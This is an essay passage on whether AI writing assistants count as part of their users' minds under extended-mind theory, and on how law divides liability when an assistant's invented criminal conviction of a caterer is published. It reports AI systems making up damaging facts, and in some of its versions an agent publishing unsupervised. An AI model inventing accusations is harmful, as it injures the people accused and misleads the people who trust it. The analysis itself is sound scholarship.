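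Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from thinking to beliefs with the case of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. Otto and Inga hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed this before he looked it up, because his notebook entry serves the same function as Inga's memory.

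Clark and Chalmers think Otto believes the museum's address even before he looks it up. One could instead say that he believes only that the address is in his notebook, and learns the address when he reads it. But we could equally say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. Nobody describes Inga that way, because the extra step explains nothing, and Clark and Chalmers think it explains nothing about Otto either. They also imagine a Twin Otto, whose body and brain are identical to Otto's, but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto believes that the museum is on 51st Street and walks to the wrong place, so the difference between the two men's beliefs is in their notebooks.

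Not every notebook is part of its owner's mind. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

- **Constant availability:** Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- **Easy access:** he can get the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he reads as soon as he reads it.
- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

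They were unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since people may pick up beliefs without consciously accepting them. Clark's *Memento's Revenge* lists only the other three. He explains that a person who endorses information automatically trusts it about as much as a clear memory and does not usually scrutinise it as she would another person's opinion. By these standards, he thinks, a book in his home library is not part of his mind. Neither is Google on a phone, because people don't automatically accept what they find there.

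### Checking an assistant against the conditions

An assistant on Dana's phone is about as available and accessible as Otto's notebook. Using it only for the newsletter need not stop it from being part of her mind, since Clark and Chalmers suggest that a waiter at a favourite restaurant could hold a regular customer's beliefs about which meals she likes. Occasional outages don't matter much either, since Inga keeps her beliefs while asleep.

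Many assistants also save notes about their users. Suppose Dana read the caterer's court record in March, found it clean, and told the assistant to remember that. If she trusts these notes and consults them whenever she writes about a local business, they meet all four conditions. Counting the notes as part of her mind could make her position worse, because her excuse in the drafting version is that she did not know the accusation was false. If the note was part of her memory, she already believed the caterer had no convictions when she printed the opposite. She would then be like the babysitter who forgot the infant's allergy.

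Dana, however, had never come across the invented conviction before the assistant generated it, so she did not already believe it if belief requires past endorsement. Dropping that condition, as Clark does, makes it hard to say what she believes, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. If Dana already believed whatever her assistant would tell her, she might believe both that the caterer had a conviction and that he did not, without having asked about either.

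*Overcoming the Past-endorsement Criterion* instead proposes a criterion based on transparency. Clark calls Otto's notebook "transparent equipment" because Otto uses it without thinking about it, as Inga uses her memory. But an AI device can feel transparent while doing things its user did not choose. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) discusses a smart tennis racket that adjusts a player's movements. The player may feel completely absorbed in her own game even though the racket is partly responsible for her shots.

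An assistant can satisfy the parity principle more easily than the conditions for belief, because the principle applies to processes. If a sentence about the caterer had occurred to Dana while she was writing, we would count that as part of her thinking. So a sentence that the assistant supplies while she works might also be part of her thinking, even though she did not believe it beforehand.

Users are most likely to fail the condition of automatic endorsement. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably not count as part of someone's mind unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Some people now use assistants this way. But the users in Shao and colleagues' study more often adapted an assistant's output than accepted it unchanged.

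The biggest difference between an assistant and a notebook is that someone else can change the assistant remotely. Clark and Chalmers point out that someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain, and the mere possibility doesn't take away her beliefs. They leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that somebody else had secretly inserted. Users of an assistant face a real possibility of such changes, because a developer can alter the model or its instructions for everyone at once, as happened with Grok's system prompt.

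### Does being connected to a mind make something part of it?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke that a pencil thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark and others of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which means inferring that something is part of a thinker because it interacts closely with one. Nerve cells, for example, interact closely with the muscles they control but are not part of them.

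They argue that we need to look instead at the kind of process involved. In their view, thinking consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve "non-derived content", meaning content that does not depend on a social convention. The ink in Otto's notebook refers to 53rd Street only because people have agreed what the marks mean, whereas Inga's thought about the street needs no such agreement. In a related objection, Robert Rupert argued in 2004 that biological and artificial memory differ too much to count as the same kind of thing. Human short-term memory, for instance, holds only a handful of letters at a time, while a notebook has no comparable limit.

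In a reply quoted in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), Clark says it makes almost no sense to ask whether a pencil is "cognitive" on its own. The same is true of a neuron, which does not think that 2 + 2 = 4 by itself but is part of something that does. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, argues that there is no fallacy, because the claim that close coupling shows where a thinking system ends is exactly what is in dispute. Nerve cells are not part of a muscle, but both are part of a neuromuscular system. An animal whose memory lacked the peculiarities of human memory would still have a memory.

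The requirement of non-derived content also rules out less than it seems to. Adams and Aizawa don't insist that every part of a thought must have non-derived content, and Otto's brain supplies some whenever he reads an entry in his notebook. Clark also imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words. We would call that memory, even though the words get their meaning from convention.

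These replies show that the notebook could be part of Otto's mind, but not that close interaction is enough to make it so. Without some limit, Dana's mind would include her internet provider. Clark's conditions are an attempt to set that limit, so whether an assistant is part of the user's mind depends largely on whether it meets them.

Adams and Aizawa argued that brains process information differently from consumer electronics, citing as evidence that brains could handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars, while the devices could not. This argument is weaker now that AI systems do all three. These abilities also make an assistant look less like a part of Dana, even though they might seem to help the case for extended minds. Nobody would mistake Otto's notebook for a second thinker, but the more an assistant can do without Dana, the more reason we have to treat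 it as a separate system that she consults.

### What language models add

Clark still thinks that people naturally extend their minds. In the abstract of *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he says it is our basic nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that incorporate non-biological resources. That may well be true of people in general, but it doesn't settle whether a particular chatbot is part of a particular user's mind.

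Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask in *ChatGPT, extended* whether a language model can itself have something like Otto's notebook. They connected a GPT model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications and called the result Digital Andy. When someone types a question, an app searches the database and adds relevant passages to the prompt. With paragraph-length passages, Digital Andy could answer a question that the model could not answer alone, about Clark's cat, Lolo.

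The model had already learned a good deal about Clark's philosophy in training, so the database was partly redundant. Smart and colleagues don't think this is a serious problem. If Inga looks up an address she could have remembered, the notebook still guides her to the museum, provided she doesn't ignore it. They are more troubled that the app, not the model, decides to consult the database, whereas Otto opens his own notebook. They therefore conclude that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, though they note that they disagree about how much this matters. A model that decides for itself when to search would avoid the difficulty.

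Their discussion is useful for Dana's case because it draws attention to where a process starts and finishes. In the usual examples of extended thinking, a person starts the process and its results then influence that person. Otto opens his notebook and then walks to 53rd Street. When Dana polishes her draft with the assistant, the text likewise goes back and forth between them. When she delegates the post, she starts the process, but the result goes straight to her readers. The agent's work that day doesn't inform anything she thinks or does before the post appears, so the agent is a poor candidate for part of her mind, however much she trusts it.

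### Between conversation and thought

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think generative AI fits neither the model of a notebook nor that of a colleague. They describe someone at a conference who calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring, then starts to criticize his writing and stops mid-sentence, unable to find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse," and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence, which still expresses the speaker's own opinion.

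They call this sort of process "midtention", a word meant to fall between "intention" and "extension". It occurs when a generative system's output becomes part of a person's intentional creation of a work, and the person keeps some sense of having made it. The system doesn't have to be an AI, and jazz musicians improvising together do something similar.

Midtention is distinguished from other ways of working with AI by its depth and width. Depth is the scale at which the system intervenes. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo call the exchange a conversation if the system supplies a whole text or paragraph. Midtention happens at a finer scale, as when the system completes a phrase while the person is writing it. A device that intervened directly in the brain would be deeper still. Width is how much context the system draws on, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever read or written.

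By this standard, the drafting version is a conversation, since Dana asks for a profile and gets a complete one. The polishing version is also a conversation if she hands over a full draft and gets a full draft back, even though the lie is entirely hers. We have to change the story to get a case of midtention. Suppose Dana types "Last year the caterer was", the assistant suggests "convicted of a hygiene offence", and she accepts it with one key and keeps writing. A week later, she might sincerely remember writing the sentence herself.

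People may adopt a suggestion because it is what they were about to write, but Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo note that people may also adopt one out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work is worse. Dana's sense of authorship would therefore be weak evidence that she had judged the claim to be true, or even that it reflected her own aims. In another of their examples, a diner is hesitating over the wine when her AI glasses whisper the name of a brand that has paid for the promotion. She can't tell whether she would have chosen it anyway.

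They deny that the AI is a social partner in these cases, because human purposes structure its output but the system has no purposes of its own. A functionalist might dispute this for AI agents, but it seems right for an autocomplete tool, and it helps describe Dana's situation. The sentence has a second source, but there is no second person to blame for it. Pressing the key was still Dana's decision, though it was easy to make without noticing.

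### One extended agent or two agents

*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) examines how "AI extenders" affect responsibility. The term comes from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold and means an AI device that does substantial cognitive work as part of its user's own thinking. The paper's example is a taxi driver who always follows a navigation app. She finds her way around the city very well with the app but could hardly navigate without it.

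Hernández-Orallo and Vold distinguish two ways of combining a person, A, with an AI system, E. In an extended agent, written A[E], only the combination acts, and the brackets show that the system isn't autonomous. In a collective agent, written A+E, two agents act together. The taxi driver and her app form an extended agent, but a delivery robot is too autonomous to be the E in one.

If Dana and her assistant are A[E], there is one agent, and asking how much of the blame belongs to the assistant is like asking how much belongs to her memory. If they are A+E, there are two agents, and we can at least ask whether they share the blame. Polishing is the best candidate for A[E], because the assistant works only on what Dana gives it and she decides what to keep.

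Delegation doesn't fit A[E] or A+E well. The agent chooses its own steps, so it isn't an extender, but it and Dana probably lack the shared intention that would make them a collective. An agent can also be something a person uses, like the police dog, and neither formula describes that.

### Devices that strengthen or weaken moral agency

Even a device that counts as part of its user's mind can affect whether she deserves blame. Telakivi and colleagues start from three conditions for being a moral agent. The person must be able to make free choices, to deliberate about what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and to be motivated by that deliberation and act on it. They describe six people whose devices help them meet a condition or stop them from meeting it. The devices are hypothetical, though much of the technology exists.

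| Person | Device | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mari, whose severe borderline personality disorder impairs her self-control | A shirt that helps her control impulses | She can make free choices about how to act on her emotions |
| Riku, who can't recognise other people's emotions but wants to respect them | A helmet that detects emotions in faces, movements and voices | He can take those emotions into account when he deliberates |
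| Lisa, who knows what she ought to do but is too depressed to start | A pump that releases mood-lifting chemicals when she tries to act | She can act on her decisions |
| Reko, who wants help with a crowded schedule | An assistant that plans his days and prompts him to act | The device ends up making his choices |
| Jari, who wants a better memory | A memory enhancer that sometimes supplies events that never happened | He bases his moral reasoning on falsehoods |
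| Sari, who is tired of the effort of being good | A device that makes moral decisions for her | She loses the motivation to do what is right |

Telakivi and colleagues conclude that an AI extender can change whether someone is fit to bear moral responsibility, at least in one area of life. Mari, Riku and Lisa become responsible for conduct that was previously excused, while Reko, Jari and Sari gain an excuse. How we should judge the last three depends partly on whether they chose the device and knew the risks. Giving up the device may also be hard, because they may have come to depend on it and lost some of the ability it replaced.

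We tend to describe the two groups differently. It seems natural to call Riku with his helmet a moral agent, which makes the helmet part of the agent. But we would say that Reko is a moral agent whose assistant is getting in his way, which makes the assistant separate from him. Telakivi and colleagues think this asymmetry may be justified. A device can be part of the system that does someone's thinking without being part of the agent, because the agent includes only the parts that give her the capacities of a moral agent.

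This is reasonable for a device that has a lasting effect on a capacity, but it is too convenient as a rule for single outputs, because Dana could count the assistant as part of herself when it found a contradiction in her draft and as outside interference when it invented a criminal conviction an hour later. One false sentence doesn't make her unable to deliberate. Jari's situation is the closest to hers, but he is worse off because his false memories presumably feel like real ones. Dana was reading text on a screen and could have looked up the court record.

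Reko is a better model for what could happen to Dana over time. If she spent a year letting an agent choose her subjects, sources and angle, she might eventually approve its decisions without making any of her own. She would have less control on the day the false report appeared, but she could still be blamed for letting her control weaken, as the driver who knows he has epilepsy is blamed for driving. She would have a better excuse than the driver if the change was so gradual that she had no reason to notice it.

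### Is automatic endorsement just carelessness?

Suppose Dana's assistant does meet Clark's three conditions. She uses it for every issue and accepts what it tells her as readily as her own memories, including the claim that the caterer has a conviction. Her failure to scrutinise the claim then helps make the assistant part of her mind, and the same failure seems to be what the caterer blames her for.

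A person's duty to check information depends on what she is about to do with it, wherever she got it. We don't call Inga careless for trusting her memory of an address, because a mistake would only mean a longer walk. If she were about to publish a claim that the museum's director had a fraud conviction, she would have to check it, even if she felt she remembered it. Likewise, Dana would have been wrong to print the false conviction unchecked even if she had imagined it herself and mistaken it for a memory.

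So the extended-mind thesis doesn't excuse her, but automatic endorsement isn't always careless either. A person can endorse information automatically with or without good enough reason to trust it, and she is careless only when she lacks that reason. The taxi driver has reason to trust her app because she has a long record of successful journeys with it. Otto has an even better reason to trust his notebook, because he scrutinised and accepted each entry before he wrote it down.

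A theory of belief may therefore not need past endorsement, but past endorsement matters a great deal when assigning blame. Nobody had checked the invented conviction before it appeared on Dana's screen, and when she accepted it automatically, she skipped the only check anyone was going to make.

If Dana were careful, she would accept the assistant's commas automatically but look up any accusations it made. By Clark's criteria, the assistant might then be part of her mind for punctuation but not for facts about crimes, where she would be using it more as he thinks people use Google. If she accepted the accusations automatically too, it might be part of her mind for those facts as well. That wouldn't help her answer the caterer's complaint, because saying she trusted the assistant as she trusts herself only describes her mistake.

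Dana would have a stronger excuse if somebody had tampered with an assistant she had good reason to trust. For example, it might have reliably marked every claim it could not confirm for two years, until the developer removed this feature without telling anyone. If Dana then saw no mark beside the conviction and printed it, she probably should still have checked such a serious accusation, but she would be less to blame than someone who never had good reason to trust the assistant.

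We could describe this Dana as a driver whose brakes someone has altered or, if the assistant is part of her mind, as a person whose memory someone has altered. Telakivi and colleagues cite Clowes, Smart and Heersmink for the view that the biggest questions about responsibility stay the same whichever description we choose. That is right about Dana's blame. In both descriptions, she is less to blame because she lost a safeguard and couldn't have known it.

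Whether the assistant counts as part of Dana's mind may matter more for judging what the developer did to her. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings can sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, reports similar concerns from critics who think theories of extended minds are too optimistic. Jan Slaby writes of "mind invasion", in which technologies shape people's feelings and habits to suit an institution, and Haraldsen argues that many digital systems serve corporate interests that conflict with those of their users. If Dana's assistant is part of her mind, a company that secretly changes it has done something to her as well as to its product. The people who can change the assistant could then still share the blame for harm, even though the assistant itself could not.

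## Dividing responsibility among user, deployer and developer

The caterer has lost $60,000 and can't collect it from the assistant, which owns nothing, so the money has to come from Dana, the deployer or the developer. Lawyers have three main ways to make them pay. Under negligence law, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under agency law, they can be liable for what others do on their behalf. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless.

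### What reasonable care costs

Californians are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*, an analysis of a bill on AI. Learned Hand, a US federal appeals judge, proposed a well-known way to decide how much care is enough. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board, he reasoned that a person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

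B < P × L

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the assistant's profile of the caterer contains a damaging falsehood, which would cost the caterer $60,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $60,000, or $1,200. If searching the court records would cost Dana $30 of her time, she was negligent not to do it. If a search would catch every falsehood, skipping it would make sense only if the chance of one were below 1 in 2,000, since $30 is 1/2,000 of $60,000. Even if a search would catch only half of all falsely reported convictions, it would save $600 on average, 20 times its cost.

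Saying she thought the chance was zero would not help Dana, because a court would use the risk a reasonable publisher would have recognised.

The developer's figures are much smaller. If one query in a million leads to a $60,000 loss, the expected loss is $0.06 per query, so a safeguard that costs $0.01 per query is worth having if it prevents more than a sixth of these losses.

The developer can also save money by applying the safeguard only where it is needed. Suppose one query in a thousand concerns a named person's alleged wrongdoing, and all the risk comes from those queries. Each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the loss, so its expected loss is $60. That would justify a much more expensive safeguard, such as having the assistant search for a court record before it mentions a conviction. A developer can't defend itself just by showing that such errors are rare, because rare errors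 are still expensive across millions of queries.

P is the weakest part of these calculations. The developer can estimate it by testing the model thousands of times. If the developer never ran such tests, the caterer could argue that a reasonable company would have.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Deployers can be negligent too. After their grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that they could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It also linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the refund, but Air Canada refused.

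In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, that they reasonably relied on the statement, and that they lost money as a result. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

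The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called it a remarkable submission. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the website.

The *Moffatt* decision is better evidence of how judges are likely to react to this argument than of what the law is. In an email to colleagues, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), the legal scholar Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so the case doesn't establish anything specific to language models. The legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an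 incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

Moffatt's claim is closer to one Dana might bring than to the caterer's, because Moffatt used the chatbot and relied on it, and the caterer did neither. If Dana had to pay the caterer, she could try to recover the money from the deployer by arguing that its assistant had misled her, but she would have trouble showing that she relied on it reasonably. Rivers saw no reason why a passenger should check one part of an airline's website against another, whereas a publisher has good reason to check an accusation of crime.

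### Where defamation law differs

The caterer's most natural claim is for defamation, and the $30 check doesn't always determine whether it would succeed. In English law, a claimant need not prove that the publisher was careless. Dana would have to prove that the accusation was true or establish another defence. Checking the records could help her show that she reasonably believed publication was in the public interest, but taking reasonable care is not a complete defence.

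American law requires some fault, and how much depends on who the claimant is. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person such as the caterer has generally had to prove at least negligence, so the calculation is relevant. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the caterer were a famous television chef, Dana's failure to make a $30 check would not be enough, even if the expected loss were far larger than $1,200. The chef would have to show that Dana had serious doubts about the conviction and published it anyway.

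Someone who repeats a defamatory statement is generally as liable as the person who first made it. So in the drafting version, Dana can't defend herself by saying the accusation came from the assistant, just as she couldn't if it had come from a neighbour.

A developer is more likely to avoid liability for its model's false statement if nobody believes it. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) stresses that the journalist chose the prompt, read the answer and recognised within about an hour and a half that it was false. He never published it. Dana, however, believed the false claim of a conviction and sent it to her readers, who cancelled their orders with the caterer. The caterer therefore has the damages that Walters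 lacked.

### Answering for one's agents

If Dana works for a company that owns the newsletter, the caterer can sue the company without showing that its managers did anything wrong, because employers are generally liable for wrongs their employees commit as part of their work. The same rule doesn't make Dana liable for her assistant, because an agent in this area of law has to be a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

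The company that supplies the program is a legal person, so it can be an agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through software made by Workday and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination.

US employment statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that Workday was such an agent. Workday's customers had allegedly given it part of an employer's traditional job, rejecting applicants, and its software had allegedly helped make those decisions rather than merely applying the employers' criteria by rote.

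Judge Lin contrasted this with an employer who sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40. Neither the company that made the spreadsheet nor the email provider that delivers the rejections is the employer's agent, because their products play no part in deciding whom to hire. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguished between delegating a function to software and delegating it to a human. If they did, she reasoned, an employer could avoid the law by buying a program to do what it could not lawfully hire a person to do.

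She also put a hypothetical case to Workday's lawyer. A vendor designs its tool, without the employers' knowledge, to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The lawyer accepted that the employers would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable as an agent either, nobody would be liable for it.

Chang argues that the line between a tool and an agent should depend on "decisional weight", meaning how much of the decision the customer has handed over. A vendor that supplies a database of candidates has none, while one whose software rejects people before any recruiter sees them has a great deal. Products that only make recommendations fall in between, and for these Chang would look at how recruiters use them. If recruiters almost never override the software, their formal right to do so makes little difference.

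An agent is supposed to act under the principal's control, but employers can't see how Workday's software reaches its results. Chang answers that a right of control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can still switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or end the contract. This is a reasonable reading of the Restatement, under which a client can have an agent whose professional judgment the client does not direct. But it makes the control requirement easy to satisfy, so the distinction between agents and ordinary suppliers depends mostly on decisional weight.

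Under Chang's test, Dana remained the decision-maker in the drafting version, because she chose the prompt and could judge the profile before she published it. In the delegation version, she handed over the decision to publish, which puts the company that supplied her agent closer to Workday's position. The caterer couldn't sue the company on this theory, though, because *Mobley* depends on employment statutes that mention agents, and defamation law has no such provision. Despite the title of Chang's essay, *Algorithm as Agent*, the agent that would pay is Workday, which used the algorithm to do its job.

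The courts have not decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, and more than 15,000 people have joined. On June 22, 2026, she let claims under California's employment law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law an agent is liable for its own conduct, so the claims against Workday do not depend on whether its customers are liable. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

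Workday is trying to stop the applicants from suing as a group. In filings of November 10, 2026, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises, the company calls itself a software vendor and says recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. It argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It also argues that applicants report the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not. But these reports are applicants' statements that they were rejected or heard nothing, which we would expect from people who join such a lawsuit, whatever the software did. Evidence of similar rejection rates at the two groups of employers would damage the applicants' case. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

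### "The AI did it"

Since January 1, 2026, California has barred the argument Air Canada made. Under Civil Code section 1714.46, enacted by Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

In the delegation version, neither Dana nor the developer could defend themselves against the caterer's claim by saying that the agent had acted on its own. They could still argue that they did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another party was more at fault, so the caterer would still have to establish a claim against each of them. Dana could blame the developer for releasing a model that invents convictions, and the developer could blame Dana for telling the model to "deal with" someone and leaving it unsupervised.

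*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) gives a good reason for banning this defence. They argue that when a company attributes a failure to "autonomous behaviour", it draws attention away from the people who trained the system, set its permissions and decided to deploy it. In the delegation version, training, permissions and deployment are all human decisions, and a court can assess each one without deciding how autonomous the agent was.

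### Defective products

Negligence claims fail if everyone took reasonable care. Product liability is meant for such cases, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends it to software. The Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice about the Directive's publication, the preamble treats AI developers as manufacturers.

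A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and any effect of its ability to keep learning. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court will presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

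A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. That would be a poor defence for a developer whose model invents criminal convictions, because everyone in the industry knows that language models invent facts. The developer could more plausibly argue that users who know this aren't entitled to expect perfect accuracy, so an occasional falsehood is not a defect.

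The caterer would probably never reach that argument, because the Directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover lost customers or a damaged reputation. If the accusation made the caterer clinically depressed, the Directive could cover losses resulting from the illness, but not orders cancelled by customers who believed the report. If an agent wiped the caterer's computer, the Directive would cover the loss of family photographs but not of customer records. Only natural persons can claim, so a catering company could not.

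In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims against AI companies. The caterer therefore has to rely on each country's ordinary law of fault and defamation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the calls for new rules after incidents with AI agents. In October, Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that lawmakers were divided over bringing the rules back.

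American courts are still working out whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims to go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in it. The caterer would have to argue that the invented conviction resulted from a design defect, such as the lack of a check on criminal accusations.

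### Dividing $60,000

In the drafting version, the developer offers the assistant directly, so there is no separate deployer. Suppose the caterer wins against both Dana and the developer. A court that compares their fault might assign 70% to Dana and 30% to the developer, in which case Dana would pay $42,000 and the developer $18,000.

No formula produces 70%. Dana deserves the larger share because she saw this particular accusation, could have checked it for $30, and decided to publish it. The developer knew only that its model sometimes invents such things, but its model produced the false accusation, and it could have reduced the risk for everyone. The Shapley value gave each of them half, but a court that compares fault also considers what each should have done.

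Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would put even more of the responsibility on Dana. His "Downstream Principle" is that whoever accepts an output is responsible for accepting it, because they were free to refuse. The provider of a language model is responsible for how the model responds to a prompt, the agent's owner for what the agent does with the response, and the end user for choosing to use the whole chain. Burgess expects attempts to blame the provider to end in "frustration and conflict".

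The principle explains why Dana's share is more than half, but it is a poor guide to the developer's share. People can refuse an output only if they can tell something is wrong with it, and a false conviction looks the same on the screen as a real one. Product-liability law exists largely because buyers can't inspect what they accept. Burgess does allow that negligent policies for offering or accepting something could change how blame is divided.

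These percentages divide only the bill, and on Kiener's view Dana and the developer would both still be fully answerable.

### A share for the assistant

Now suppose the court decides that the assistant was a co-agent and assigns 55% of the responsibility to Dana, 25% to the developer and 20% to the assistant.

| Party | Without a share for the assistant | With a share for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
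| Dana | 70%, $42,000 | 55%, $33,000 |
| Developer | 30%, $18,000 | 25%, $15,000 |
| Assistant | None | 20%, $12,000 |
| The caterer receives | $60,000 | $48,000 |

Under several liability, where each party pays only its own share, the caterer never receives the assistant's $12,000. Dana saves $9,000 and the developer saves $3,000, both at the caterer's expense. Holding the assistant responsible therefore lowers what the humans pay, though it may sound like a stricter approach to AI. A California court would probably have to reject this allocation under section 1714.46, since the humans would be using the AI's independent contribution to reduce what they owe.

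One remedy is joint liability, which lets the caterer collect the whole $60,000 from either Dana or the developer. Whoever pays too much can then try to recover the excess from the other. If they divide the assistant's $12,000 in proportion to their own shares, 55 to 25, Dana takes on another $8,250 and the developer another $3,750, for totals of $41,250 and $18,750. Each total is within $750 of what that party would have paid if the assistant had never had a share, so the court had little need to decide how responsible the assistant was.

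Joint liability also protects the caterer if one of the humans can't pay. Suppose the shares are 70% and 30% again, but Dana has only $5,000. Under several liability, the caterer gets $5,000 from her and $18,000 from the developer, and $37,000 goes unpaid. Under joint liability, the developer pays the remaining $55,000 and has a claim for $37,000 against Dana, who has no money left.

Critics usually object that joint liability is unfair to the developer, which was 30% at fault but pays about 92% of the damages. It would also give lawyers a reason to add a rich company to every lawsuit, however small its part, and many American states have restricted joint liability for this reason. The objection is strongest where the company's fault was trivial. But if the developer didn't pay the $37,000 beyond its share, the caterer would bear that loss despite having done nothing wrong. California keeps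 joint liability for economic losses, such as lost business, but makes each defendant pay only its own share for harms such as distress.

The EU Directive also favours the injured person. Several companies can be jointly liable for the same damage, an act by a third party does not reduce what they owe, and they can't exclude liability to the injured person by contract. If an agent's defect and a hostile instruction from Dana together destroyed someone's family photographs, the developer would owe the full amount, but might be able to recover some of it from Dana under national law.

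Contracts can still move the cost between companies. Chang points out that Workday already negotiates with its customers over who covers legal claims. A newsletter company could bargain for similar protection, but Dana, who clicked "accept" on standard terms, probably couldn't.

### An assistant with its own money

Another remedy is to make the assistant able to pay damages. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the legal status of "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in a 2018 open letter. Burgess suggests that the law might treat AI agents first as artifacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals.

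Legal personality does not require moral agency. A company can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits even though it cannot feel guilt. The law could likewise let an assistant hold money and be sued. If one query in a million causes a $60,000 loss and the assistant's share is 20%, or $12,000, a charge of $0.012 per query would cover that share on average.

But the charge would come from users or the developer, so humans would still pay. If the purpose is to compensate victims, the developer could pay the same $0.012 into an insurance policy or a compensation fund without making the assistant a person. The Directive already lets EU countries set up schemes for people who can't get compensation from anyone liable.

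Legal personality could also leave victims worse off, because a company that creates a legal person can usually limit its losses to what it puts in. If the developer gave the assistant only $1,000, the caterer would be $11,000 short, and the developer could say it had met its obligations. The law could require a larger fund, but somebody would have to set the amount, and one fault in a model might harm thousands of people.

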